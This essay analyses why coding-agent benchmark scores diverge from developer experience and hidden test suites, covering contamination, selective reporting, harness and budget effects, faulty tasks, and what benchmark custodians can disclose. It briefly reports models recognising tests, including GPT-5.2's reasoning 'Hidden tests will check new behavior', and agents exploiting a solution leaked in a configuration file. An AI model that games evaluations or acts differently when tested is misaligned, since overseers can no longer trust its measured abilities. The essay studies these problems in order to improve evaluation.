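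Chen and colleagues also matched seven kinds of work to the seven benchmarks and tested whether a model's advantage on a benchmark predicted its advantage in ratings for that kind of work. For the two Claude models, the correlation was 0.66. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the paper reports −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the seven pairs of figures in the table give about +0.30. With seven points, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, so GPT-5's overall rating is much better evidence of a disagreement between benchmarks and ratings than the negative correlation is.

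Ratings measure how satisfied developers are, not how much an agent helps them, and METR's first trial showed that developers can think AI is helping when it is slowing them down. In the OpenHands study, users also rated only about 5% of sessions. In a much smaller experiment, *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) assigned each of 33 people one of three agents for a SWE-bench task. The paper attributes the gains in satisfaction more to how well an agent interacted with people than to how well it solved problems.

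Adding simulated users to a benchmark may bring its ranking closer to real users' opinions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares three benchmarks with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real people's sessions with coding agents. Kendall's coefficient was 0.53 for a benchmark with no user, and 0.60 and 0.80 for two with simulated users, the higher figure being for the paper's own benchmark. Such differences can be very small in practice. With five models, for example, ordering one more pair correctly raises the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.8.

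### Developers' own estimates

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover more people. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. METR asked them how much AI had increased the value of their work, which is different from speed. Someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not be worth a day's work.

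The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The median estimate for speed in 2026 was higher, at three times. Other ways of asking about value in 2026 gave medians as low as 1.4 times.

The main bias is that people seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. This is close to the survey's 1.3 for the same period. Their measured speed with AI was 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents exaggerated by the same factor, the reported doubling in value in 2026 would really be an increase of about a third. This is only a rough guide, because value isn't the same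 as speed and the survey covered many people in other jobs.

METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in two or more answers. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

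Respondents thought AI was helping more in 2026 than in 2025, which agrees with the direction of benchmark results. This is weaker evidence than two surveys a year apart would be, because respondents gave both figures in 2026. Anyone who had heard that AI was improving quickly might have remembered the older tools as less useful than they had seemed at the time.

### Estimates from the code that engineers produce

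Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex using public code records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each pull request and added up each contributor's hours by day. An engineer who merged an estimated 30 hours of work in one day must have had help or done some of it on other days.

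| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

The first figure represents just two days, so the rise from 2% to 8% looks rather uncertain. The rest of the data are stronger evidence, since only about 1% of days reached 24 hours in the last three quarters of 2025 combined.

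The main bias is that these hours overstate the time AI saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built something simpler or left it out rather than spend 30 hours on the same code. Epoch AI therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. The judges also disagreed about the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

The trend again matches the direction of benchmarks, but part of it could come from changes in how engineers write code. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, even though they were slower. The judges had instructions not to rely on length, but if they still assigned more hours to longer code, engineers who let AI write more of their code would appear more productive each quarter.

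### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Public projects on GitHub also record what happens to pull requests written by agents, and there are far more of these than any trial could produce. METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits (saved changes to code) at about 4% in early 2026. The AIDev dataset collects agents' pull requests with their reviews and outcomes. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that SWE-bench leaves out review and merging.

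It is tempting to rank agents by the share of their pull requests that projects accept. The main bias is that people choose which tasks to give to which agent. Suppose developers use North's agent mostly for small fixes and South's mostly for new features:

| | Small fixes accepted | Features accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's agent | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |
| South's agent | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% |

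South's agent does better on both kinds of work, but its overall acceptance rate is 21 points lower. Differences in projects' standards can distort the comparison in the same way if one agent is popular with strict projects and another with lenient ones. Comparing agents within the same project reduces this problem, but developers may still give the agents different kinds of tasks. Acceptance rates also leave out work that developers reviewed and discarded before submitting it.

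So far, these records can't confirm or contradict the trend on benchmarks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for treating agents as a single group or for not examining how their results change over time. Even a long series of acceptance rates would be hard to interpret, because developers may give better agents harder work, and the rate could then stay level or fall despite the improvement.

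## Explaining a divergence without seeing the tasks

A model may nearly match a rival on public benchmarks but fall far behind it on a hidden suite. Field trials and usage records are rarely precise enough to show which result to believe, and outsiders can't read the hidden tasks to look for faults. Outsiders can still narrow down the cause of the gap, because each possible cause should affect some models, tasks and budgets more than others.

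### Nine explanations and what they predict

In this table, a model's "drop" is how much lower it scores on the hidden suite than on the public one, compared with other models that have similar public scores.

| Explanation | Across models | Across task ages | Across budgets | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of the public test | Models that saw the public tasks drop more | Their advantage disappears on tasks newer than their training | Their public scores are high even on a small budget | New tasks made in the same way as the public ones |
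| Selective reporting | Developers' own figures are higher than other people's | No effect | No effect if the limits match | An outsider reruns the public benchmark with the developer's settings |
| Different harness or budget | Slow models drop more, as do models built for another harness | No effect | The extra drop shrinks as limits rise | A bridge run, then larger limits |
| Broken hidden tasks | Most models fail the same tasks | More failures as the software that tasks rely on changes | A larger budget doesn't help | Run known good solutions through the grader |
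| Real difference in skill | The same models also do badly on other tests of that skill | Similar on old and new tasks | Some of the drop remains at large budgets | A second benchmark of the same skill |
| Saturated public test | Models that nearly tie in public spread out on the hidden suite | No effect | Public scores barely change, but hidden ones may rise | A harder public test of the same kind |
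| Leakage of hidden tasks | Models that saw the hidden tasks drop less, so their rivals look worse | Their advantage disappears on newly written hidden tasks | Their hidden scores are high even on a small budget | New hidden tasks |
| Recognition of the test | Only models that act differently in tests are affected | No effect, unless old tasks are easier to recognise | No clear prediction | The same tasks without signs of testing |
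| Chance | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | Ups and downs without a trend | More runs, more tasks and paired results |

Several causes can act at once, and scores alone aren't always enough to tell them apart. For example, DeepSeek V4's drop on PortBench could come from tuning to public tests or from weakness in other programming languages.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

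OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found faulty tests and contamination in the same public benchmark. OpenAI had its o3 model attempt every task 64 times, then had engineers examine the 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
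- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs in one function. The task description covers only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

In the audit, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models to test what they had memorized. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. But GPT-5 had the solutions and could keep changing its approach, so the test shows what models can recall when questioned this way, not how often they rely on memory when solving tasks.

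GPT-5.2's own attempts are better evidence that memory affects scores. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination therefore helps especially on faulty tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet requirements the task doesn't state. The leading model in September scored 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks, perhaps partly by guessing well, unless Vals AI had repaired some of them. If 16% of a hidden suite's tasks were also faulty and the model had never seen them, it could score up to 16 points lower even if it did just as well on the rest.

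#### Attempts to measure the effect of contamination

It is still unclear how many points contamination adds. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified with similar bug fixes from the same projects that weren't in the benchmark. Models saw only the bug report and had to name the files that needed changing. With three guesses, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, with an even wider interval. The comparison fixes were also public, so the models may have trained on them too, in which case the gap would understate the effect of contamination.

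Yang and colleagues also distinguish between answers that reach a model through training, through a search during the test, and through the harness. Each route requires different evidence. When the team ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 35 of them returned a page about the task in the top ten results, and seven led directly to information about the solution. An agent with internet access could therefore score well on public tasks without having trained on them. On hidden tasks it would find nothing, and the resulting drop in its score would look just like one caused by contaminated training data.

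#### Reporting the best of many results

Developers can also raise a public score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer.

Picking the best of several versions or runs can raise a public score through luck alone. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified typically varies between runs with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 3 points above their average. Picking a lucky run could therefore explain a small gap between public and hidden scores, but is unlikely to explain one of 20 points. Reporting only favourable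 benchmarks can have a much larger effect.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers can also try many versions on a closed benchmark and disclose only the results they like. The benchmark's custodian can prevent this by publishing every result, or at least the number of versions it tested.

### How much the set-up changes a score

Time limits can produce score gaps as large as those people usually attribute to contamination. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public suite of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With up to 32 times as long, the first gap mostly closed and the second shrank to 5 points, so most of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in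 speed.

Timeouts ended more than half of the failed attempts under the standard limits. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Strong models are affected too. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, it scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the usual limits and 92.1% with more time. A time limit also penalises a model on a slow server, so a custodian that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware could lower the score without changing the model.

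Limits on tokens and submissions also affect scores, by very different amounts on different benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by researchers at the UK's AISI, who gave six models far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The first column of figures shows the gain from raising the budget beyond the largest that evaluators typically use. The second shows the gain from a model's first submission to its best.

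| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | +0.3 points | +14.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 | +14.2 |
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +17.3 |

Evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Pro, and the experiment raised the limit to 30 million, so the small gains in the first two rows don't mean that software agents need few tokens. The second column is partly a best case, because in half of the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct.

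McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. A hidden suite with a tight budget may therefore make new models look closer to old ones than they are.

The choice of harness can affect scores mainly through the token budget. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. A model's success rate changed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If a custodian sets a tight token limit, the same model could score much lower in a harness that uses more tokens.

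Even small technical repairs can change a result. Buchanan and colleagues cite a Z.ai check in which fixing Terminal-Bench 2.0's computing environments, without changing the instructions, shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and by default shows only results from after the upgrade. If Epoch AI had combined the old and new results in one trend, models would have seemed to improve suddenly that month.

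Evaluators may not know that their settings differ. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting. CAISI has since decided to run its coding evaluations offline.

### Evidence for the other explanations

Tasks can be broken even after careful checking before release. People and AI models had reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its developers had looked for ways to cheat, but Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tests enforced rules missing from the instructions, and some tasks allowed too little memory or time. Twelve tasks broke after release because they depended on software packages or websites that later changed. A hidden suite can decay in the same way, but outsiders can't report the faults as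 they did for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had more than 50 open reports within months.

Repairing those tasks changed some scores by up to 12 points but mostly preserved the order of 19 agents, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.958. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from the general trend and rose three places, while GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less than expected. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Faulty tasks can therefore create a gap between two strong models even if they barely affect the overall correlation.

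**Skill and saturation.** A public benchmark can measure a narrower skill than people assume. According to Brand and Denain, annotators estimated that engineers who knew the code could complete about 90% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour. A model that handles short fixes well but long projects badly would score well on that benchmark and poorly on a hidden suite of long tasks. If most leading models can complete nearly all the short fixes, their public scores will also be too close together to distinguish them. People often keep using a benchmark after this happens. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of a toxic language test that could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use after 2024.

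**Leaks from hidden suites.** The evidence shows ways hidden suites could leak more than proven leaks. When a custodian sends its tasks to a developer's servers, only trust and contracts keep them out of later training data. Answers can also leak within the test itself. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file of Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. Yang and colleagues confirmed that benchmark material had leaked through the harness or evaluation software in four of the nine public set-ups they audited. Keeping tasks secret doesn't prevent this kind of leak, as with the project histories in SWE-bench Pro.

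**Recognition of the test.** Models sometimes recognise tests. In the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC puzzles' colour code without being told what the puzzles were. Neither example shows that recognising the test changed how hard the model tried. If it did, the change might affect both suites, and the gap between their scores would not show it. Refusals are easier to detect, and a custodian could report how often each model refused. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals.

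**Chance.** *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores, each averaged over 500 tasks, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. If results on each task were equally inconsistent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks would grow to 4.3 points over 60, not counting variation from the choice of tasks.

### What a custodian can disclose

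A custodian can release a lot of evidence about a benchmark without releasing its tasks. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content (such as its questions and answers) private and making its design public. The design includes what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

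#### Bridge runs

When public scores come from developers, the most useful disclosure is usually a bridge run, which CAISI came close to doing with PortBench. If a gap remains after a bridge run, neither selective reporting nor a difference in set-up between the two suites can explain it. Contamination still could, because a model that has memorized the public tasks will still do well on them.

The custodian should also report scores as a curve over token budgets instead of a single number, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If a model's hidden score is still rising at the token limit, the limit is lowering the score. If the curve flattens well before the limit, more tokens probably wouldn't help in that harness.

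#### Results for each task

Custodians can label their tasks T01 to T60 and publish which models solved each one. Outsiders can then compare models task by task, estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance, and look for tasks that strong models fail and weak ones pass. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have used the data to test its conclusions.

Few organizations do this even when secrecy isn't an issue. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed two models performed equally well. None had released the individual results an outsider would need to check the claim, although the file would typically be only a few megabytes.

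A table of passes and failures is much less likely to contaminate future models than questions and transcripts are. Contamination is the usual objection to releasing detailed results. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, withholds results for individual private tasks to protect people's data, but anonymous passes and failures would reveal far less than the agents' answers. A developer that could submit many versions of a model and see each pass or failure could still use the results to tune the next version, so the custodian should limit the number of submissions.

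Labels can also show how private each task is. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes recalculating METR's trend using only the tasks METR labeled fully private, which made progress look slower. The contributor couldn't tell whether this reflected reality or the small sample, and filtering the tasks may also have changed how difficult the set was.

#### Human completion times

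If skilled people have completed a hidden task under the same conditions as the agents, the task is possible. Their times also show whether the hidden suite has longer tasks than the public one. METR provides such times for most of its tasks. An expert's guess at how long a task would take is less useful, because it doesn't show that anyone can pass the grader.

#### Retired and sample tasks

A custodian can publish tasks when it replaces them, so that readers can judge their quality. It could follow Terminal-Bench, which retires a task as saturated when all the latest models solve it five times out of five. But tasks retired this way are the easy ones, so they may not be typical of the rest.

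A random sample is better evidence. CAISI notes that evaluators can share data on a representative subset and still keep a held-out set. But a small sample can't establish that the whole suite is sound. If 14 of 60 hidden tasks were broken, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

Publishing tasks or their descriptions also helps developers prepare. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's published descriptions of its HCAST tasks would let a developer create or buy training data for the same skills. Training on such data could make the hidden score less representative of other work, even though it isn't contamination in the narrow sense.

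#### Outside auditors

An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the tasks, run the reference solutions and check the transcripts. This is the most direct way to rule out broken tasks.

AI can reduce the work of checking tasks for faults. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents check 34 tasks from another suite, Harbor-Index. The agents flagged 14, and the suite's team confirmed faults in 12 of them. But people found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer. An auditor that uses a commercial model for this sends the hidden tasks to that model's developer, so an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers would be safer.

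An outside evaluator can also test a commercial model without showing the developer the test tasks. Trask and colleagues put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and secret prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data even while using it. The evaluator, AVERI, couldn't copy the model, and the enclave was meant to stop Google from reading the prompts. This setup greatly reduces the risk of leaks, but in the pilot AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's services to verify the enclave. The pilot used prompts rather than long agent tasks, and ran a fairly small model on a single graphics processor.

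#### A suite fixed in advance

If a custodian chooses its tasks and scoring rules before seeing any results, it can't pick the ones that make a particular model look bad. CAISI says it fixed its suite in advance. A custodian could let outsiders verify such a statement by publishing a cryptographic hash of the suite beforehand. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but an auditor can later use it to confirm that the custodian didn't change them.

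Hidden suites still need repairs, so the custodian should also publish a version number with each score. *GUIGuard-Bench* recommends recording the exact version of the data, code, prompts and judge for every private evaluation. In Terminal-Bench's numbering, a change to the first number means evaluators must run the agents again. A change to the second means they only need to regrade the old attempts, and a change to the third means the old scores remain valid. The custodian of a hidden suite could use this system without revealing what changed in any task.

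### An invented case: 3 points behind in public, 25 behind in private

Suppose North reports that its new model, Maple, solves 78% of a public benchmark of 500 bug fixes, and South reports that its new model, Rowan, solves 75%. A custodian of 60 hidden tasks then finds that Maple solves 36 of them (60%) and Rowan solves 21 (35%). The table shows how the gap between Rowan and Maple, and the best explanation for it, change as the custodian releases more information.

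| Latest disclosure | Public gap | Hidden gap | Leading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | 3 points | 25 points | Contamination, set-up and skill are all plausible |
| Results for each task | 3 | 25 | A tight budget |
| Bridge run | 12 | 25 | Set-up or selective reporting, for part of the gap |
| Larger budget | 4 | 15 | Budget for part, the rest unclear |
| Human times | 4 | 3 on short tasks, 29 on long ones | Weakness on long tasks |
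| Outside audit | 4 | 30 on sound long tasks | Weakness on long tasks, or a leak to North |
| New hidden tasks | 4 | 30 on new long tasks | Weakness on long tasks |

**Average scores.** The hidden tasks are clearly harder, but that doesn't explain much of the gap. If they were harder by the same amount in log-odds for both models, then given Maple's fall from 78% to 60%, Rowan would fall from 75% to about 56%. The gap has grown by 22 points (unpaired standard error 9), and chance would produce a change this large less than 2% of the time. At this stage, many readers would suspect that South had trained Rowan on the public benchmark.

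In the task-by-task results, Maple alone solved 18 tasks and Rowan alone solved three. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.0015, so luck is a very poor explanation for the gap on the hidden benchmark. The custodian also reports how each attempt ended. Rowan ran out of tokens on 11 of the 18 tasks that only Maple solved, which suggests that the token budget contributed to the gap.

**Bridge run.** Maple solves 77% of the public tasks and Rowan solves 65% when both run in the custodian's harness with the same budget as on the hidden suite. Rowan is now 12 points behind, so 9 of the 22 extra points don't come from the hidden tasks. Either the set-up lowers Rowan's score or South reported an unusually good result. The other 13 points have a standard error of about 7, even with pairing, and could be due to chance.

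**Larger budget.** The custodian allows four times as many tokens on both suites. Rowan's public score rises to 74%, almost exactly what South reported, so there's no longer a reason to suspect selective reporting. Maple scores 78%. On the hidden suite, Maple solves 38 tasks and Rowan 29. The budget accounted for 10 points of the original 25-point gap, and 15 remain.

Skilled people took less than an hour on 32 of the hidden tasks, about as long as they took on the public ones. Maple solves 26 of these and Rowan 25. On the 28 longer tasks, Maple solves 12 and Rowan four. The short hidden tasks resemble the public ones but are new to Rowan, so if contamination had greatly inflated its public score, it should have fallen well behind on them too. It is only one task behind, but the 95% margin on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so contamination could still have added several points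 to Rowan's public score.

**Outside audit.** An auditor finds that five of the long tasks reject correct solutions. Both models had failed four of them, and Maple had passed the fifth. Without these five, Maple solves 11 of the 23 remaining long tasks and Rowan solves four, so the gap is about the same as before. The auditor also notes that the custodian tests Maple through North's servers but runs Rowan, an open-weight model, on its own servers, so only North could have seen the hidden tasks.

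**New hidden tasks.** The custodian writes 20 new long tasks after both models are released. Maple solves nine and Rowan solves three. A leak should not help Maple on these tasks, but Maple again leads by 30 points. Across all 43 sound long tasks, Maple alone solved 15 and Rowan alone solved two. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

None of these disclosures includes a check of whether Rowan acts differently when it recognises a test, though it would be odd if that affected only long tasks. A company that mostly needs short repairs could reasonably choose Rowan if the extra tokens are cheap enough. For longer projects, it should prefer Maple.
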